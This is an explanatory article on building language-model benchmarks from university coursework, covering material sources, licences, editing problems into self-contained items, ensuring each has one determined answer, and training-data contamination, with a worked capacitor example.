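# Building language-model benchmarks from university coursework: sources, unambiguous answers and contamination

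## What a coursework benchmark is

A coursework benchmark is a test set for language models whose questions come from university assignments, examinations or exercises. Language models are programs that learn patterns from large collections of text and use them to produce new text, including solutions to physics problems. A benchmark gives each model the same questions and marks the answers by the same procedure. The score is usually the share of questions answered correctly. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the American standards agency NIST calls automated benchmarks a common measurement instrument, particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. It also accepts that they cannot meet every aim of evaluation.

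Since about 2021, researchers have taken benchmark questions from university courses, where lecturers have already written and solved the problems. But many of these problems and solutions are also on the open web, so the models being tested may have been trained on them.

### Items, answers and training data

The unit of a benchmark is the item: one question together with its reference answer and the rule for grading replies. An early coursework test, by Drori, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Neural Network Solves, Explains, and Generates University Math Problems* (the paper first circulated in 2021), includes this question from MIT's first calculus course. A bacteria population stands at 4,000 at time zero and grows at a rate of $1000 \cdot 2^t$ bacteria per hour after $t$ hours. What is the population after one hour? A student adds up the growth over the hour:

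$$4000 + \int_0^1 1000 \cdot 2^t \, dt = 4000 + \frac{1000}{\ln 2} \approx 5443$$

An instructor solution is this working as course staff write it out for the class. The final value is the reference answer, and many grading procedures check only that. The grading rule therefore has to specify how to interpret the reference answer and which equivalent forms to accept. Here the published answer uses "log" for the natural logarithm, where the formula above uses "ln", and a reader who takes it as base ten gets about 7,322. A reply of 5,443 is correct, but a program that only compares characters would reject it.

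Codex, the OpenAI model that Drori and colleagues tested on these questions, was trained in two stages. In pretraining, a model predicts hidden or upcoming words in an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal settings when it is wrong. Developers usually do this once, at great expense. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on a narrower collection, which for Codex was computer code. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's Minerva on a set of MIT problems named OCWCourses. Minerva was fine-tuned mostly on scientific preprints and web pages full of mathematical notation. Course materials can enter the training data at either stage.

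A model's training cutoff is the date after which no documents entered its training data, so an exam that went online later ought to be new to the model. Drori, Zhang and colleagues (2022) relied on this in *From Human Days to Machine Seconds* when they assembled twelve machine-learning finals from MIT, Harvard and Cornell. Three of the MIT finals, from 2021 and 2022, went online after the developers had trained the models under test. This protection is good but incomplete, because lecturers reuse questions. For example, MIT's spring 2022 final shares three questions with its autumn 2017 final.

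Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers, exact or reworded, in a model's training data. Reworded copies matter because a problem can reach a model with its structure intact through blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups, according to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026). In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) compare this to two students who can't be told apart by their exam scores because both got 92%, one by reasoning and the other by having seen the answer key. They also ask of any leak whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it. Privacy would not have helped if a problem sheet was on a public course page for years before anyone turned it into a benchmark.

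The mathematics test by Drori and colleagues already involved most of the choices that later designers had to make. They drew 25 questions at random from each of seven courses, six at MIT and one at Columbia, leaving out any that needed a picture or asked for a proof. Codex wrote a short program for each question, and the program's output (a number, an equation, a vector, sometimes a plot) served as the answer. The researchers included the Columbia course, which had no materials online, to check that Codex was not merely repeating its training data. They reported that the method solved 81% of the questions automatically. The scoring was more lenient than an exam's, because when an attempt failed, the procedure added a similar solved question to the prompt and tried again, with up to five such examples. It needed the correct answer to know that an attempt had failed.

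### Why designers turn to coursework

Good test questions are slow to write. *From Human Days to Machine Seconds* estimates that faculty take days to write a machine-learning final, and a benchmark may need hundreds of questions. In a specialised field, the question writers must also be specialists. When Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to test models on quantum science for *QuantumBench*, they found only 64 quantum mechanics questions in GPQA, a well-known set of expert-written science questions. A much larger collection of 500,000 quantum question-answer pairs came entirely from language models and was intended for fine-tuning. Minami and colleagues instead collected 769 questions from fifteen courses and textbooks, all written by human experts.

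Worked solutions are the second attraction. Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues (2024), in *U-MATH*, point to an earlier collection of 728 mathematics problems, GHOSTS, that has no reference answers, so that a person must mark every reply. An instructor solution removes that obstacle. Its intermediate steps are useful too: Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Classroom Final Exam*, broke instructors' solutions into smaller questions to find where in a long derivation a model goes wrong. (Their benchmark is CFE-Bench for short.)

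Gao and colleagues favor coursework mainly because students have already sat the questions. Newly written or crowdsourced problems, they argue, keep errors and ambiguities that years of teaching tend to filter out. This is plausible, but classroom use is much better at exposing mistakes that students notice and complain about than gaps that a lecturer fills by explaining aloud, since those gaps do no harm in class. CFE-Bench itself still needed 945 hours of screening, revision and checking by 17 expert annotators.

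Coursework can also come with student results to compare models against, which few purpose-built benchmarks have. For the machine-learning finals, the teaching assistants and instructor who had marked the students' exams also marked the models' answers, following the same instructions.

And much of the material is free. MIT OpenCourseWare, its counterpart at Delft and the LibreTexts library of open textbooks all put teaching materials online for anyone to read. Permission to republish them as a test is another matter. Gao and colleagues thank six instructors by name for authorising the use and release of their problems, whereas Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, a study since withdrawn, describe permissions as hard to get because instructors wanted to set the same questions again. (EECS is electrical engineering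 and computer science.)

### What a student examination lacks as a model test

An examination depends on the rest of the course. A question need not define a symbol that the lecturer has used for ten weeks, but a model that receives only the question has to guess what the symbol means. Minami and colleagues therefore added missing notation and definitions by hand, with help from a language model. A later part of a question may also need the result of an earlier one. The machine-learning finals have around nine questions each, with around seven parts per question. To turn single parts into items, the researchers added the shared set-up and, where necessary, the solutions to earlier parts.

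A person then marks the student's script. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) gives the example of attorneys judging written answers in the bar examination, and doubts that evaluators can always treat a model's answers in the same way. A human marker can see that a candidate used the right method but made a sign error. The staff who marked the machine-learning finals gave full, half or no credit. A grading program that checks only the final value can't make such judgments, and much coursework requires them. Of the 4,550 question parts that Zhang and colleagues collected, 1,821 (40%) required an open answer and another 182 required an image.

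Designers who want automatic marking must discard such questions or find a substitute for the marker's judgement, and either choice affects what the benchmark measures. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns in its best-practice document *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that automation pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. QuantumBench may be an example. Of its 769 items, 575 are algebraic calculations and only 50 test conceptual understanding, although problem sheets in quantum physics lean towards calculation anyway.

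Examiners also assume that candidates have not read the solutions. Invigilation and a new paper each term mostly ensure this for students, although questions worth 8.5% of the points on MIT's spring 2022 machine-learning final had appeared on earlier finals. A language model may have read all the past papers and their solutions, and outsiders usually can't check because they have no access to a commercial model's training data.

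A deeper objection concerns the meaning of the score. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that psychologists and educational testers calibrate their instruments on a particular human population, and that the scores need not keep their meaning outside it. The condition they want evaluators to check is measurement invariance:

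$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Here $X$ is the score on a test question, $\xi$ is the underlying trait the test is meant to measure, $g$ is the group a candidate belongs to, and $F$ is the probability distribution of the score. The condition is that two candidates with the same amount of the trait must have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Suppose that a student who can do a certain integral has nearly always understood the chapter, while a model can do it because it has seen many similar ones. The condition then fails, and the same mark is evidence of understanding for the student but of exposure to similar integrals for the model.

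Their worked example is a personality test, and the argument applies less fully to a physics final, because few lecturers calibrate an exam statistically and a wavelength is right or wrong whoever calculates it. The objection does count against inferring from a pass mark that a model grasps the subject as a student would, though not against simply reporting how many problems it solved. Zhang and colleagues invited that inference when they said their benchmark tested models' ability to fulfil the graduation requirements for MIT degrees.

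### The line of work, 2021–2026

The sizes below are counts of whole questions or problems, except for the machine-learning and MIT curriculum sets, where they are counts of question parts. The 4,550 parts in the MIT curriculum set belong to 1,679 questions.

| Year | Benchmark | Source | Size | Answer type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Mathematics courses, Drori and colleagues | Six MIT courses, one Columbia course | 175 questions | Numbers, equations, plots and other program output |
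| 2022 | OCWCourses, Lewkowycz and colleagues | MIT OpenCourseWare | 272 problems | Numbers or symbolic expressions |
| 2022 | Machine-learning finals, Drori and colleagues | Twelve finals from MIT, Harvard and Cornell | 646 question parts | Multiple choice, numbers, expressions, open text |
| 2023 | MIT curriculum set, Zhang and colleagues | 30 MIT courses in mathematics and EECS | 4,550 question parts | Expressions, numbers, multiple choice, programs, images, open text |
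| 2024 | U-MATH, Chernyshev and colleagues | Unpublished problems from courses on the Gradarius teaching platform | 1,100 problems | Free-form answers |
| 2025 | QuantumBench, Minami and colleagues | MIT and Delft OpenCourseWare, LibreTexts | 769 questions | Multiple choice, eight options |
| 2026 | CFE-Bench, Gao and colleagues | Instructors' and courses' public web pages | 449 problems | Named values: numbers, formulas, other |

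Designers build these sets in roughly the same way. They collect problem sheets, examinations and instructor solutions, and check which of these they may use. They rewrite each question to be self-contained, meaning that it can be solved from its own text and figures alone. They remove questions that reasonable readers could answer in different ways, which often excludes proofs and essays. They grade replies by matching text, by using algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal, or by using a judge model, a second language model that checks whether a reply agrees with the reference answer. To guard against leakage, they look for signs that a model has already been exposed to the questions, prevent it from accessing the answers during the test, and may leave some questions unpublished.

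## Collecting course materials and making each question stand alone

Designers can take problems from open courseware sites, open textbooks, instructors' web pages or a university's private archives. The source largely determines which subjects the benchmark covers, whether the problems have solutions, and who may republish them. Designers then have to edit the problems, because few make complete sense without the rest of the problem sheet.

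### Open courseware and open textbooks

MIT OpenCourseWare offers materials from more than 2,500 MIT courses, including lecture notes, problem sheets, past examinations and, for some courses, instructor solutions. Minami and colleagues took 657 of QuantumBench's 769 questions from thirteen of these courses, 19 from a course at Delft University of Technology and 93 from a LibreTexts textbook.

| Source | Course or textbook | Questions |
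|---|---|---|
| MIT | Quantum Physics I | 130 |
| MIT | Optics (2009) | 122 |
| MIT | Quantum Optical Communication | 118 |
| LibreTexts | Physical Chemistry I, Quantum Mechanics | 93 |
| MIT | Relativistic Quantum Field Theory I | 81 |
| MIT | Optics (2014) | 49 |
| MIT | Quantum Computation | 43 |
| MIT | Introduction to Applied Nuclear Physics | 38 |
| MIT | String Theory and Holographic Duality | 23 |
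| MIT | Relativistic Quantum Field Theory II | 21 |
| Delft | Quantum Information Processing | 19 |
| MIT | String Theory | 17 |
| MIT | Relativistic Quantum Field Theory III | 8 |
| MIT | Introductory Quantum Mechanics I | 5 |
| MIT | Computational Quantum Mechanics of Molecular and Extended Systems | 2 |

Three courses supplied 370 questions, almost half the benchmark. This probably reflects which lecturers set many short calculations and published the solutions more than how important the topics are. Course titles are also a poor guide to content. Minami and colleagues relabelled every question by its content, and although the optical communication course had supplied 118 questions, only 57 in the whole benchmark were labelled photonics. Another 37 were labelled mathematics, although none of the fifteen sources is named as a mathematics course.

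Fields with more questions have more influence on the overall score. With 157 questions on optics and 18 on nuclear physics, a model that improves by ten percentage points in optics gains two points overall, while the same improvement in nuclear physics adds about a quarter of a point. The fields also differ in difficulty, so Minami and colleagues advise against comparing one model's scores across them.

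A field's questions can also reflect the style of a single book. Nearly all of the 86 quantum chemistry questions came from the LibreTexts volume, and 64 of the 86 require a numerical answer. The 212 quantum mechanics questions came mostly from MIT courses, and only 21 require one. A model that scores better in one field than the other may therefore just be better at arithmetic than at algebra, or the reverse.

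Missing solutions skew the selection further. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Why doesn't every course have solutions to assignments, quizzes and exams?* explains that instructors sometimes withhold solutions so they can reuse the problems. One course's *Assignments* page on the site gives outside users the problems without the solutions, and instead offers sample problems with solutions from an earlier term. A designer who needs reference answers will therefore collect more from lecturers who no longer use their problems or don't mind students finding the answers.

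Open textbooks supply many exercises in a consistent style. They suit introductory subjects best, since large first-year courses have the most readers. Their licences vary. The Learning Agency's *Where to Find Open-Licensed Texts for Open Educational AI Projects* describes LibreTexts as covering twelve disciplines under several licences, including one from the publisher CK-12 that prohibits AI training. A benchmark designer therefore has to check the licence of each book, and sometimes of each chapter.

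### Instructors' pages and university archives

Many lecturers post exams and homework on their own web pages, where advanced and unusual courses are easier to find. CFE-Bench took its 449 problems from such pages; 305 are text only and 144 include an image. Gao and colleagues count 173 problems in physics and 110 in mathematics, together 63% of the benchmark. Mathematics accounts for 98 of the text problems but only 12 of those with images, while electrical engineering has 17 text problems and 27 with images. Mechanical engineering has 22 problems with images, and economics has 23 text problems. Most of the remaining subjects have few problems.

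A personal web page often carries no licence, so its author keeps the ordinary rights of copyright. The six instructors who authorised the use of their materials for CFE-Bench also checked the problems and reference solutions, which an open licence would not have required. Seventeen annotators with at least a master's degree did the rest of the checking. For each problem, they decided whether it was too simple, whether its target answer was well defined and whether the solution's steps were correct. They spent 945 hours in total, or about two hours per problem kept, including time spent on problems they rejected.

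A university can also draw on its own archive. In the largest such study, *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected 5,579 questions from examinations, assignments and exercises in 50 courses at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Of these, 3,933 were in English and 1,646 in French, and 62% of the total were multiple choice. Staff submitted the material voluntarily, the researchers used it only with its owners' permission, and an institutional review board approved the collection.

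GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models in 2023, answered each question with the request worded eight ways. The most common of the eight answers was right on 65.8% of the questions for GPT-4 and 52.2% for GPT-3.5. At least one of GPT-4's eight answers was correct for 85.1% of the questions, which matters for a student who can recognise a right answer but not produce one. With a pass mark of 50%, the most common answers would have passed between 80% and 100% of the sampled courses, depending on the degree programme. GPT-4 also graded the open answers, including its own, and its marks averaged about 2.75% higher than those of teaching staff.

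These pass rates cover only the parts of a course that fit into text. About 57% of the collected material did not qualify, which implies that the collection originally had some 13,000 questions. Borges and colleagues left out everything that depended on a figure, as well as laboratory work and projects, which have no single answer to mark. They expected the models to do worse on questions with figures. The EPFL result is therefore good evidence that the written assessments were vulnerable in 2023, but weaker evidence that a model could have earned the degree.

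An archive gives researchers real students' marks on the same questions, which public sources rarely have. For 197 of the EPFL questions, the researchers could compare GPT-4 with the student average. GPT-4 mostly succeeded where students did, but it failed some questions involving long derivations on which students did well.

At the University of Illinois, Chen, Eggl and colleagues, in *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper from 2026, went further and mixed models' answers to twelve conceptual questions in with student scripts, so that the teaching assistant marked them without knowing who had written them. Across 24 assignments from three computing and numerical methods courses, six models scored between 93% and 98%. These scores are far above the EPFL figures, but the difference can't be used to measure progress between the two studies because the sample is tiny and the courses differ.

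Archives of past examinations can also lack answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built *NLPBench*, a test of 378 questions from Yale's final examinations in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, and preferred questions that were hard to find online. Of the 606 questions in their breakdown by type, 437 had an answer on file. Nine in ten multiple-choice questions had one, but only about two thirds of short-answer questions did, so a designer who keeps only questions with answers ends up with a larger share of multiple-choice questions.

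### What a licence allows and why instructors refuse

MIT OpenCourseWare, the textbook publisher OpenStax and all the sources of QuantumBench use the Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial-ShareAlike licence (CC BY-NC-SA). Under MIT OpenCourseWare's *Privacy and Terms of Use*, anyone may copy and adapt the material, which includes rewriting a problem as a benchmark item, but they must credit the source, indicate their changes, avoid commercial use and release any published adaptation under the same licence. Minami and colleagues therefore released QuantumBench under CC BY-NC-SA and recorded the course title, lecturer and web address for its source materials.

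MIT's definition of "non-commercial" depends on how the materials are used, not on who uses them. A company may use them to train its own staff, but nobody may sell them or works derived from them. By the same reasoning, an AI company could run QuantumBench on its models in-house, but a testing firm could not charge for access to the questions. Printing the score in an advertisement for a paid model is harder to classify. MIT OpenCourseWare acknowledges "gray areas" in *How does MIT define non-commercial use?* and asks users in doubt to contact its staff. The terms also forbid using MIT's name in promotion without written consent, which matters when naming a benchmark.

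Share-alike also limits how designers can guard against contamination, because anyone who passes the material on may not add legal terms that restrict what the licence permits. A designer who publishes items adapted from MIT problems can ask developers not to train on them, but a binding clause forbidding it would probably break the licence. Such a clause might not achieve much anyway, since Creative Commons (2025) advises that copyright law often permits AI training whatever the licence says, and that choosing a stricter licence is not an effective way to prevent it. A designer can avoid the licensing problem by keeping the adapted items private, since the share-alike duty applies to works that people publish or distribute.

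Some material falls outside the general licence. MIT's course pages include third-party content marked "all rights reserved", which MIT shows under US fair use. MIT OpenCourseWare's *How is "all rights reserved" content different* explains that users may view this content but have no automatic right to copy or modify it. A diagram from a commercial textbook can therefore make an otherwise free problem unusable. OpenStax books carry a notice, quoted in UH Libraries' *Intellectual Property, Copyright, & AI*, saying that they may not be used to train language models or "otherwise be ingested" without permission. Sending an exercise to a model as a test question might count as ingestion, so it is safer to ask for permission first.

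Permission for uses the licence doesn't cover usually comes from the lecturer, because MIT's faculty keep ownership of most of what they prepare for the site, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *FAQ*. Lecturers have good reasons to refuse, since a benchmark with reference answers is a public answer key. OpenIntro, which publishes free textbooks, explains in *Why don't we make all exercise solutions public?* (2021) that students who rely on a solution manual can get every homework answer right without understanding it. OpenIntro also worries that teachers would use its books less if solutions were public, and it has no practical way to tell students from other people online.

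A lecturer who agrees to release a problem under a CC BY-NC-SA licence cannot later withdraw permission from users who follow its terms. A designer who can promise to keep the problem unpublished is therefore asking the lecturer for much less.

### Turning a problem sheet into items

An invented problem from a course on electric circuits shows what the editing involves. The sheet gives students this text and a small diagram:

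> 3. The 20 µF capacitor in Fig. 2 starts at 12 V. At t = 0 the switch closes.
>
> (a) Find the time constant τ.
>
> (b) Sketch the voltage for the first 100 ms.
>
> (c) Hence find how long the capacitor takes to discharge.

Fig. 2 shows a 6 kΩ and a 3 kΩ resistor in parallel, so that once the switch closes, charge can drain through either. In theory the voltage never quite reaches zero. The lecturer has therefore told the class to treat a capacitor as discharged when its voltage has fallen to 1% of the starting value. A separate solutions file gives the working for parts (a) and (c):

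$$R = \frac{6 \times 3}{6 + 3} = 2\ \text{k}\Omega, \qquad \tau = RC = 40\ \text{ms}$$

$$V(t) = 12\,e^{-t/\tau}, \qquad t = \tau \ln 100 \approx 184\ \text{ms}$$

The editor first extracts the text from the PDF. *PhysUniBench* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 3,304 physics questions from textbooks, examinations, exercises and competitions, used MinerU to turn PDFs into structured text and images. Such programs save a lot of typing, but their worst mistakes look normal. In some older PDFs, for example, µ comes out as "m". Our 20 µF capacitor then becomes 20 mF, a thousand times larger, and the correct answer to part (c) changes from 184 milliseconds to 184 seconds. A model that correctly solves the altered question would get no credit.

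Photographs and handwriting are even riskier. When Chen and colleagues gave models screenshots of assignments, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 lost marks in some settings because they misread equations and numbers. The newer models in the study had less trouble. A designer who uses a model to transcribe old scans should still have a person compare each result with the original page.

Formulas need separate attention because a symbol's position affects its meaning. If the extraction program flattens the exponent in $12\,e^{-t/\tau}$, the text becomes "12e-t/τ", which a reader could take as $12e$ minus $t/\tau$. Designers usually retype formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language that records superscripts and fractions explicitly. Song and colleagues had experts check every Yale question for LaTeX errors. That check catches a missing bracket but can miss a wrong sign, because the formula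 is still valid LaTeX.

Editing problems for consistency can introduce errors. Gao and colleagues standardised notation, units and symbols across CFE-Bench, which helps when problems come from dozens of courses. But changing units can also change the formulas, as it does between Gaussian and SI units in electromagnetism. An editor who then converts the question but not the solution leaves the item with a wrong answer key. Translation carries the same risk. Wang and colleagues translated problems from other languages into English or Chinese, then checked by hand that the technical meaning was unchanged.

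Next the editor pairs each problem with its solution. Most of QuantumBench's sources keep the two in separate files, and the numbering may not match if the lecturer has reordered the sheet. A solutions file from another year is more dangerous. If last year's capacitor was 10 µF, the old file gives 92 ms for part (c). The method is right and the value is plausible, so nobody will notice the error without reworking the problem. At EPFL, Borges and colleagues removed questions that lacked either the question text or a solution, but that filter would not catch a problem paired with the wrong solution.

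Splitting a problem into parts changes what it tests. Part (c) begins with "Hence" because the student already has τ from part (a). The editor can print "τ = 40 ms" in the new item, which leaves a single logarithm to calculate, or restore the circuit and let the model find τ itself. The second version is harder than part (c) was in class, and a mistake with the resistors loses the whole mark. Both versions are acceptable, but they measure different things, and a benchmark that mixes them without a rule will have items of quite uneven difficulty.

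Borges and colleagues copied the shared introduction into each question that depended on it. This is enough for part (a), but part (c) would still lack the result of part (a). Song and colleagues instead kept related questions together and gave them to the model as one conversation. That is closer to a real examination, but the model carries its mistakes forward, so a wrong τ can make every later answer wrong. Answers can also leak between items. If the item for part (c) states τ, and an evaluator uses that item as a worked example in the prompt for part (a), the prompt contains the answer to part (a).

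Part (b) requires a sketch, so the editor of a text-only benchmark has to drop or replace it. The editor might ask instead for the voltage at 40 ms, which is 12 V divided by $e$, or about 4.4 V. The question is reasonable, but no instructor has set it or written its solution, so the claim that the material has been tested in the classroom no longer holds for that item.

Missing notation and definitions are the hardest things to restore, because the editor may not know that anything is missing. The only clue that "discharge" has a special meaning here is the "ln 100" in the solution, which isn't on the problem sheet. Many engineers instead count a capacitor as discharged after five time constants, which gives 200 ms. A good check is to have someone solve the problem from the edited text alone and, if they don't reach the instructor's answer, to find out which assumption they lacked.

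Minami and colleagues used the language model gpt-oss-120b to help find such gaps, and it was also one of the models they tested. If it flagged mainly the ambiguities that affected its own answers, the final wording might favor it over the other models. There is no evidence that this happened, and people made the edits, but using a model from outside the comparison would easily avoid the risk.

An editor can restore too much. One CFE-Bench problem about a charged material between two metal plates tells the solver to neglect fringing fields, the distorted electric fields at the plates' edges. That assumption belongs in the question because the intended answer depends on it. But if the editor of the circuit problem added "use τ = RC", the question would no longer test whether the model knows the formula.

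Benchmark designers have handled figures in different ways. The EPFL study excluded them, while PhysUniBench pairs every question with a diagram. QuantumBench gives models only text, so its questions must describe any geometry in words. One of its optics questions describes a mirror in the plane $x = 0$, with a light source 1 mm above it and a screen one metre away, and asks for the spacing of the bright fringes. This question can be solved without a drawing, but Minami and colleagues suspect that the models they tested did relatively poorly in optics partly because spatial arrangements are hard to follow in prose.

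A description can also reveal part of the solution. In the circuit problem, a student has to see from the diagram that the resistors are in parallel. The edited text has to include this fact, so the question no longer tests whether the student can read the circuit. If a question keeps its picture, the picture may be unnecessary. Gao and colleagues removed image problems that were solvable without the image. On PhysUniBench, DeepSeek V3, a text-only model, answered 16.9% of the open-ended questions correctly, and 34.3% of those in optics. Unless the model received descriptions of the diagrams, the text must have been enough to solve the questions it answered correctly.

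Finally, the editor looks for duplicates, because lecturers reuse problems. A repeated problem counts twice towards the score and makes the benchmark look larger than it is. QuantumBench takes 171 questions from two editions of an MIT optics course, from 2009 and 2014, but Minami and colleagues do not describe checking them for repeats. Borges and colleagues removed duplicates from the EPFL set, and Gao and colleagues looked for them by combining a model's similarity comparisons with expert review.

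Similar wording doesn't reliably show that two questions are the same exercise. Last year's version of the circuit problem, with a 10 µF capacitor, is the same exercise with one number changed. Changing one word to put the resistors in series, however, makes it a different calculation. An automatic filter loose enough to remove the 10 µF version would probably remove the series version too, so a person has to decide which questions are duplicates.

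After all this, part (c) has become an item that a stranger to the course can solve:

> A 20 µF capacitor starts with a voltage of 12 V across it. At t = 0 a switch closes, and the capacitor begins to discharge through a 6 kΩ resistor and a 3 kΩ resistor in parallel. Treat the capacitor as discharged when its voltage has fallen to 1% of the starting value. How long after the switch closes does this happen? Give the answer in milliseconds, to three significant figures.
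>
> Reference answer: 184 ms

The answer does not depend on the starting voltage, but the editor keeps it because students also had to realise that they could ignore it. Part (a) becomes a second item with the same opening two sentences, the question "What is the time constant of the discharge, in milliseconds?" and the reference answer 40 ms. The two items are not independent, since a model that combines the resistors wrongly will fail both. Anyone calculating the benchmark's margin of error should therefore group them as one problem, so the dataset needs to record which sheet and question each item came from.

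## Keeping only questions with one determined answer

A self-contained question can still have more than one right answer. Without the 1% threshold, both 184 ms and 200 ms would be defensible answers to the capacitor item, but 200 ms would be marked wrong if the answer key listed only 184 ms.

### What "uniquely determined" means

To check a question, list every way in which a competent reader could reasonably take it, and collect all the correct answers under each reading. Treat two answers as the same if they are only different ways of writing one thing, as $1/\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{3}/3$ are. The answer is uniquely determined if exactly one remains. In symbols, let $R$ be the set of reasonable readings, $A_r$ the set of correct answers under reading $r$, and $\sim$ the relation "equivalent to". The condition is

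$$\left|\,\Big(\bigcup_{r \in R} A_r\Big) \Big/ \sim\,\right| = 1$$

where the vertical bars count the groups of equivalent answers. A count of zero means that the question contradicts itself. A count above one has two possible causes, and they need different repairs.

A question can lack a single determined answer because it has several readings. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a study of how irrelevant text changes models' answers, gives the example of computing the covariance of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 3, 4, 5). Statisticians divide by the number of pairs when the data are the whole population, which gives 5/4, and by one less when the data are a sample, which gives 5/3. The question doesn't specify which case applies. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), a review of nine widely used test sets, found similar problems with unclear timing conventions and units.

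The other cause is that a single reading has several correct answers. "Find an eigenvector of this matrix" is clear, but any non-zero multiple of a correct answer is also correct. Missing data can have the same effect. If a question asks how far a car has travelled while accelerating uniformly from rest, but gives neither the acceleration nor the time, any distance is possible.

When a question can be read in more than one way, the editor has to state the convention, which can take very little text. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of six physics benchmarks by physicists at Yale and elsewhere. One question, from a set of research-level challenges called CritPt, asked for the lowest energy of a well-known model of interacting spins, to three decimal places. Some physicists write the interaction with Pauli matrices $\sigma$, others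 with spin operators $S = \sigma/2$. Each term multiplies two of these operators, so the second convention makes every energy a quarter as large. The auditors added the formula for the energy, which left the question with one answer.

Naming the exact quantity also removes ambiguity, since "Find the energy" could mean the total energy or the energy per particle. When the answer is a formula, the question should list the symbols it may contain, because a pendulum's period can be written in terms of its length or its angular frequency. *CMT-Benchmark* (Pan, Berg and colleagues, 2025) required question writers to define every such symbol in the prompt and told models not to introduce new ones.

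When a question has only one reading but many correct answers, the editor can narrow it, for example by asking for the eigenvector of length one whose first entry is positive. Alternatively, the editor can ask for all the solutions in a fixed order. In one question, Pan and colleagues ask for two whole numbers in a specified order, separated by a semicolon.

A question needs to specify the precision of its answer because a tolerance doesn't consistently determine which answers are the same. If answers within 1% of each other count as the same, then 100 matches 101 and 101 matches 101.9, but 100 doesn't match 101.9. Asking for three significant figures gives each exact value one written form. *ReSTI* (2026), an audit of a test of spatial and temporal reasoning, combines most of these repairs in a checklist. For every question, the auditors recorded the source data, object, time, frame of reference,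 quantity, unit, answer format and policy for wrong options. They accepted 1,782 of 2,064 questions, some only after correction.

The word "reasonable" is the hardest part of the definition to apply. School physics questions don't state that space is Euclidean, and a rule requiring them to would reject them all. Ansari and colleagues count a missing assumption as a defect if the intended answer depends on it and a solver cannot infer it unambiguously from the text. This test is workable, but it still depends on who the solver is, because a lecturer's own students would infer much more than a physicist from another field.

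Questions that cannot be fixed can still be useful. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark curated by mathematicians, turns some rejected submissions into a separate test in which the right response is to point out that the question has no determined answer. A model fails if it gives a specific answer or declines without engaging with the mathematics.

### How designers have applied the rule

Three problem sets that are not typical coursework benchmarks are useful for comparison. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents QFT-Bench, a set of 75 problems in quantum field theory, some of them heavily adapted from courses and textbooks. CMT-Benchmark has 50 original problems on the theory of condensed matter, such as solids and magnets. *Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of about 250,000 problems for training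 models rather than testing them, but its published filter is unusually explicit.

| Set | What the answer must be | What the designers left out | Who applied the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCWCourses | A number or expression that a program can check | Proofs and open-ended short answers | Contractors |
| QuantumBench | Uniquely determined, with a clear match between question and answer | Questions without such an answer | Researchers, with a model flagging ambiguities |
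| CFE-Bench | Well-posed and objectively verifiable | Yes/no and multiple-choice questions, physical experiments | Experts, with some model-assisted checks |
| QFT-Bench | A closed-form expression for a well-defined target | Problems that need no substantial reasoning or calculation | Researchers, after reading a model's trial answers |
| CMT-Benchmark | A single, verifiable solution that a program can read | Questions that fail this test | The question writers and fellow experts |
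| Big-Math | A single answer in closed form | Multiple choice, true/false, yes/no, multi-part questions, proofs | Text patterns and a model, with samples checked by hand |

Some of these rules require only an answer that a program or judge can check, but a question that meets this condition can still have more than one defensible answer. The spin question from CritPt asked for a number to three decimal places, which was easy to check, but two numbers were defensible.

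OCWCourses is the earliest of the six. Lewkowycz and colleagues took problems from MIT courses such as solid-state chemistry, differential equations and special relativity, and had contractors make each one self-contained with a clearly marked final answer. Of the 272 problems, 191 have numerical answers and 81 have symbolic ones. In 2022 the largest version of Minerva solved 17.6% of them, compared with 7.1% for PaLM, the general model Google built it from. When Minerva tried each problem 64 times and the researchers took its most common answer, the score rose to 30.8%. Majority voting works best when correct answers match and wrong ones vary, but a question with several correct answers would split the correct votes.

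Minami and colleagues chose QuantumBench questions that had one determined answer, then added the multiple-choice options. Options can resolve an ambiguity in a question. If the covariance question offers 5/4 but not 5/3, for example, only one reading is possible. Some of QuantumBench's distractors represent misinterpretations of the question, which is good practice unless the supposed misinterpretation is a reasonable reading, because the distractor is then a second correct answer.

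Removing the options from a multiple-choice question can leave it with more than one correct answer. "Which of these is a prime factor of 30?" has one answer if the options are 4, 5, 6 and 9, but three without them. Albalak and colleagues faced this problem when they used a model to turn multiple-choice questions into open ones, and they had the model check that each new question could stand without its options. In total, 88,983 rewritten questions passed the model's checks, and 47,010 of those survived the later filters.

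Big-Math's main filters look for unwanted types of question, such as proofs and multiple-choice questions. A simple text search catches phrases such as "prove that", or the letters A, B, C and D in order, ignoring names like "rectangle ABCD". The language model Llama-3.1-70B then looks for cases the search missed. In each round of development, the researchers read 100 problems the model had flagged and 100 it had passed, and added the model's difficult mistakes to its instructions. They stopped when the filter caught over 98% of the unwanted type, usually after five to eight rounds. The filters flagged 117,018 multiple-choice questions, 87,984 questions with several parts and 40,509 proofs, with some questions flagged as more than one type.

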